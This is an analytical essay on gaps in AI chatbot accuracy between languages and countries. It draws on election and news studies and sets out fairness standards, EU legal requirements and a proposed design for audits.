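A model's overall error rate can fall while the gap between languages grows, if errors fall faster in English than in other languages. The States United Democracy Center, a US organisation that tests chatbots on voters' questions, found that factual errors fell from 8.2% to 0% for ChatGPT and from 6.9% to 0% for Google's AI between autumn 2025 and winter 2026. This is a large improvement, but it doesn't show that the gap has narrowed.

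### Assistants that search the web

A test before the 2026 US midterm elections suggests that web search does not remove the gap between languages, even though the language in which an assistant learned a fact should matter less when it can look the fact up. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue asked six assistants about voting in ten states, with search switched on. They wrote 15 questions for each state, on matters such as registration, identification and postal voting, and asked each question in English and Spanish, which gave 900 answers in each language.

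In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% in Spanish. The drop was 7 points for GPT-5.5, 10 for Grok 4.3, 14 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and more than 20 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark. The share of outdated or false answers rose from 12% in English to 18% in Spanish. Most of the remaining difference came from accurate answers that omitted something a voter needed, such as a step without which officials would reject the ballot.

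The overall drop is too large to be due to chance, but GPT-5.5's drop might not be, because each model answered only 150 questions per language and answered each question only once. The reviewers also knew which language they were grading. They checked their consistency by making side-by-side comparisons of the answers with the largest differences, but this would not catch a small, steady bias. The researchers tested five of the six assistants through developers' interfaces rather than the apps that voters use.

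Spanish is one of the best-documented languages in the world, so this gap is not a low-resource problem. One explanation ISD offers is that assistants find fewer sources in Spanish. State election rules are written mainly in English, and a search in Spanish may miss them. This would make the voting gap partly a match effect, but the study cannot confirm this because it included no questions about Mexico or Spain for comparison.

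Search can also bring in worse sources. Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor* (2026), which compares chatbots' political answers across languages, found Russian state or state-linked media in the search results for 14 of 98 answers in Russian and none of the 98 matching answers in English, though these sources may not have influenced the answers. The same project found no meaningful difference between languages in any of seven models on two questions about US elections, so the language of a question does not always matter.

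### Errors that users cannot see

Assistants that search also give links that users can use to check the answers, but the largest study of news questions suggests that these links are often little help. For EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in the European Broadcasting Union and North America put 30 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Their journalists reviewed 2,709 answers and found a significant problem in 45% of them and a significant problem with sources in 31%, such as a link that did not support the claim. Answers in languages other than English were significantly more likely to have no links, which left users of those languages with less to check.

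The assistants also rarely warned users by declining to answer, refusing only 17 of 3,113 questions. Separate BBC research, which the EBU cites, found that just over a third of British adults completely trust AI to summarise information accurately.

Incomplete answers are especially hard to spot. A voter who reads a correct description of postal voting has no reason to suspect that it leaves out a deadline. Users could compare answers in two languages, but only if they read both, and if the answers differed, they would not know which to believe. In Policy Genome's tests without search, Qwen3.7 Plus confirmed in Russian that Romania had annulled the first round of its 2024 presidential election, but denied it in English and Romanian, so a Romanian who compared those two answers would have found the same error in both. The error appeared in two of three test rounds.

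The EBU study is weaker evidence about which languages do worst. The share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26% to 67% across 23 sets, one for each combination of broadcaster and language. With about 120 answers in each set, chance alone would produce a range of roughly 18 points, so most of this 41-point range needs another explanation. Language could be the cause, but so could the strictness of the journalists or how easily an assistant could read a broadcaster's website, since each question asked the assistant to use that broadcaster's reports. EBU warns that the study was not designed to compare languages. The EBU (2025) press release describes the problem as "not tied to language". The problem did occur in every language, but the study does not show that it was equally bad in each.

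There appears to be no second international round yet. The EBU was still relying on the 2025 results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). By then, 10% of people in the Reuters Institute's survey used chatbots for news, up from 7% a year earlier.

### The same terms for everyone

A developer could reply that offering everyone the same terms is not a promise of equal quality. The developer did not cause the shortage of text in Yorùbá, and a weak assistant may be better than none. Some developers list the languages they support, and people can choose a model made for their own language.

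For now, that last option does not help much. N-ATLaS, a small model adapted to Nigerian languages, got 12% of the Nigerian questions right in Hausa and 8% in Yorùbá, while GPT-5.6 got 29% and 22%. Users can also easily miss a list of supported languages when the chatbot answers fluently in a language that isn't on it.

The objection weakens the case for a duty to make models equally accurate in every language, which may be impossible when the training text does not exist, but not the case for a duty to tell users about the errors. A developer can measure its model's error rate in Yorùbá much more easily than a user can, and it needs no new training text to tell users that most answers of a certain kind are wrong.

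### How the mix of questions changes the burden

How many errors a person receives depends on what they ask as well as the language they use. Let *h* be the share of someone's questions that are about their home country, and let *A* and *N* be the associative and non-associative error rates:

expected error = *h* × *A* + (1 − *h*) × *N*

The table applies this to the group averages from the 13-language benchmark.

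| Questions about home | Low-resource language | High-resource language | Difference (points) | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 53.9% | 29.8% | 24.1 | 1.8 |
| Half | 41.7% | 16.8% | 24.9 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 34.4% | 9.0% | 25.4 | 3.8 |
| All | 29.5% | 3.8% | 25.7 | 7.7 |

Both groups get fewer wrong answers when they ask more about home. The gap between their error rates stays at about 25 points whatever share of their questions is about home, but the ratio grows because users of high-resource languages have so few errors left. The match effect therefore helps everyone who asks about home without making the two groups more equal.

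Most of these models date from 2024, so the error rates are far too high for a leading chatbot today. The mixes are assumptions. The calculation also assumes that people spread their other questions evenly over the 12 foreign countries in the benchmark, although people in Nepal probably ask about India much more often than about Greece.

The calculation also assumes that people live in the country tied to their language, which leaves out migrants and linguistic minorities. For a Nepali speaker who lives in France, questions about French schools, taxes and clinics are non-associative, so the error rate that matters most to this person is closer to 54% than to 30%. Spanish-speaking voters in Arizona are in a similar position, and a wrong answer about the country they live in could cause them to lose their vote.

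### Three standards that conflict

Fairness between users could mean at least three things:

- *Equal accuracy across question languages* means that the average over all countries is the same in every language, so there is no language effect.
- *Equal accuracy across countries* means that the average over all languages is the same for every country, so there is no country effect.
- *The best achievable accuracy for the worst-served group* means choosing, out of all the systems a developer could build, the one in which the group with the lowest accuracy does best.

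The invented accuracies below show how these standards can conflict. A developer starts with the system in the top row and can make only one change.

| System | English, US facts | English, Kenyan facts | Swahili, US facts | Swahili, Kenyan facts | Language gap | Country gap | Lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 90% | 60% | 70% | 50% | 15 | 25 | 50% |
| Weaker English | 70% | 50% | 70% | 50% | 0 | 20 | 50% |
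| More Kenyan facts | 90% | 84% | 70% | 60% | 22 | 8 | 60% |
| Better Swahili | 90% | 60% | 88% | 58% | 2 | 30 | 58% |

Adding Kenyan documents to the training text narrows the gap between countries. But if most of the documents are in English, it helps English speakers more and widens the gap between languages. Improving the model's Swahili almost closes the gap between languages but widens the one between countries, because the model has more American facts than Kenyan ones to express. In this example, people who ask in Swahili about Kenya are the worst-served group, and adding Kenyan documents helps them slightly more than improving the model's Swahili does.

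Weakening the English version makes the two languages equal and narrows the gap between countries, but everyone who asks in English gets worse answers and nobody gets better ones. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality.

Real measurements have the same weakness. Hupkes and Bogoychev measure parity as the difference between a model's best and worst languages, and they warn that this difference can be small simply because scores are low. Of the 11 models they tested, the chat version of Qwen2.5 72B had by far the smallest difference, 8 points, because it answered only 2.5% of questions correctly on average. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 34.4% and had a difference of 34.8 points. In the Nigerian tests, the gap between Nigeria and the other two countries was 30 points in English and 16 in Yorùbá. Judged by equality across countries, Yorùbá would be the fairest language to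 ask in, although it had the lowest accuracy for every country.

A system can also be equally accurate across languages and across countries and still fail many people. If accuracy is 90% when the language of a question matches the country it asks about and 60% when it doesn't, two languages can have the same average accuracy, and so can their two countries. But a migrant who asks about their new country in the language of their old one gets four times as many wrong answers as a neighbour who grew up there and asks in the local language.

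Focusing on the worst-served group avoids levelling down, but it can give that group too much priority. A developer who applied the principle strictly would raise accuracy from 30% to 32% for a language with a thousand speakers rather than from 40% to 70% for one with a hundred million. Giving the worst-served group extra weight, but not absolute priority, avoids that result.

Equality still matters when people compete. If English-speaking voters get much better information while Spanish-speaking voters get no more errors than before, the Spanish speakers may still have less influence over the election. Students competing for university places may be disadvantaged in the same way. This is a reason to improve the Spanish answers first, but not a good reason to make the English ones worse, since that would mislead more voters. A sensible rule is to aim for better answers for the worst-served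 people and to use the gaps between languages and countries to find out why they are badly served.

### What developers publish and what the law requires

Some developers publish scores by language. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5, which describes the model's tests and risks, reports results in more than a dozen languages on a translated version of the MMLU exam. A translated exam is useful for measuring the effect of language, but MMLU was written in English and includes subjects such as American history and law. A model that scores well in Swahili can therefore work in the language but may know little about Kenya.

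The choice of questions can change which languages seem to need work. When Hupkes and Bogoychev replaced locally written questions with translations from English, individual models' scores in some languages changed by up to 22 points, but the ranking of the models stayed the same. Translated tests may therefore be good enough for choosing between models, but not for deciding which languages to work on.

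The EBU has asked developers to publish their results regularly by language and market, but European law does not clearly require this. Under Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, developers of general-purpose models must document their tests and give regulators the results on request, but Annex XI does not list accuracy by language among the required contents. Article 13, which covers high-risk systems, is more relevant. It requires their instructions to state, where appropriate, how well the system performs for the specific groups it is meant to serve, which could include speakers of a particular language. But in education, the high-risk uses are decisions such as admitting or marking students, so a chatbot that helps with homework would not normally be covered.

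The EU's Digital Services Act is more explicit about language. Article 34 requires very large platforms and search engines to assess risks, including those to elections and public debate, and to take regional and linguistic aspects into account. This applies to a chatbot only if the European Commission has designated it, or a service it belongs to, as very large. Even then, the company does not have to publish error rates. Existing law may still be useful, and the EBU and its members are pressing regulators to enforce it. In the United States, ISD recommends that policymakers give developers incentives to be transparent and to allow independent evaluation.

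### What an audit should contain

None of the studies described so far is enough to judge a chatbot by all three standards. The voting study covered one country, the school study used questions that weren't specific to any country, and the broadcasters mostly asked about the same international news. To separate the language, country and match effects, an audit needs to ask questions about every country in every language. It should also include large linguistic minorities, such as Spanish speakers in the United States, and report their results separately.

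Native speakers should write the questions about their own country in their own language, and translators should then translate each question into the other languages. If auditors wrote everything in English, translation errors would lower the scores of every language but English. The answers should include names, dates, places and procedures as well as countries, to limit guesses of a default country. They should also come from many documents, unlike the Nigerian statistics, most of which came from a single report.

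Auditors should test the free version of the product that people use, both with search on and with it off. A language gap that appears only with search off is mainly a problem with the model's memory, while one that remains with search on may come from the search results. Auditors should ask each question several times because answers vary. They should grade false, outdated and incomplete answers separately from refusals, and check any automated grader against human graders in each language.

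Measuring the difference in accuracy between two languages to within 5 points would take about 700 questions at the accuracy levels in the voting study, if the answers in the two languages were unrelated. Asking the same questions in both languages reduces that number. The size of the reduction depends on how often the model gets a question right in one language and wrong in the other.

Picking out the worst-served group by its score also tends to understate that group's accuracy. Suppose an audit has 13 languages, 13 countries and 100 questions per country, and the true accuracy is 60% for all 169 language-country pairs. The lowest-scoring pair would still come out at about 47% by chance. Auditors can avoid this by using half of the questions to find the lowest pair and the other half to measure its accuracy.

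The published results should include:

- accuracy in every cell, with the number of questions and a confidence interval
- the language, country and match effects, each with its own interval
- the accuracy of the worst-served group
- expected error for several mixes of home and foreign questions

Developers could make the last of these much more useful by publishing the share of questions about each country, without revealing any conversations. Unlike outside auditors, they can see what people ask about in each language.

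An audit describes a chatbot only at the time of the test, so auditors should repeat it after major updates and compare the results cell by cell. A smaller gap between languages should count as progress only if accuracy rose in the weaker language, rather than falling in the stronger one.
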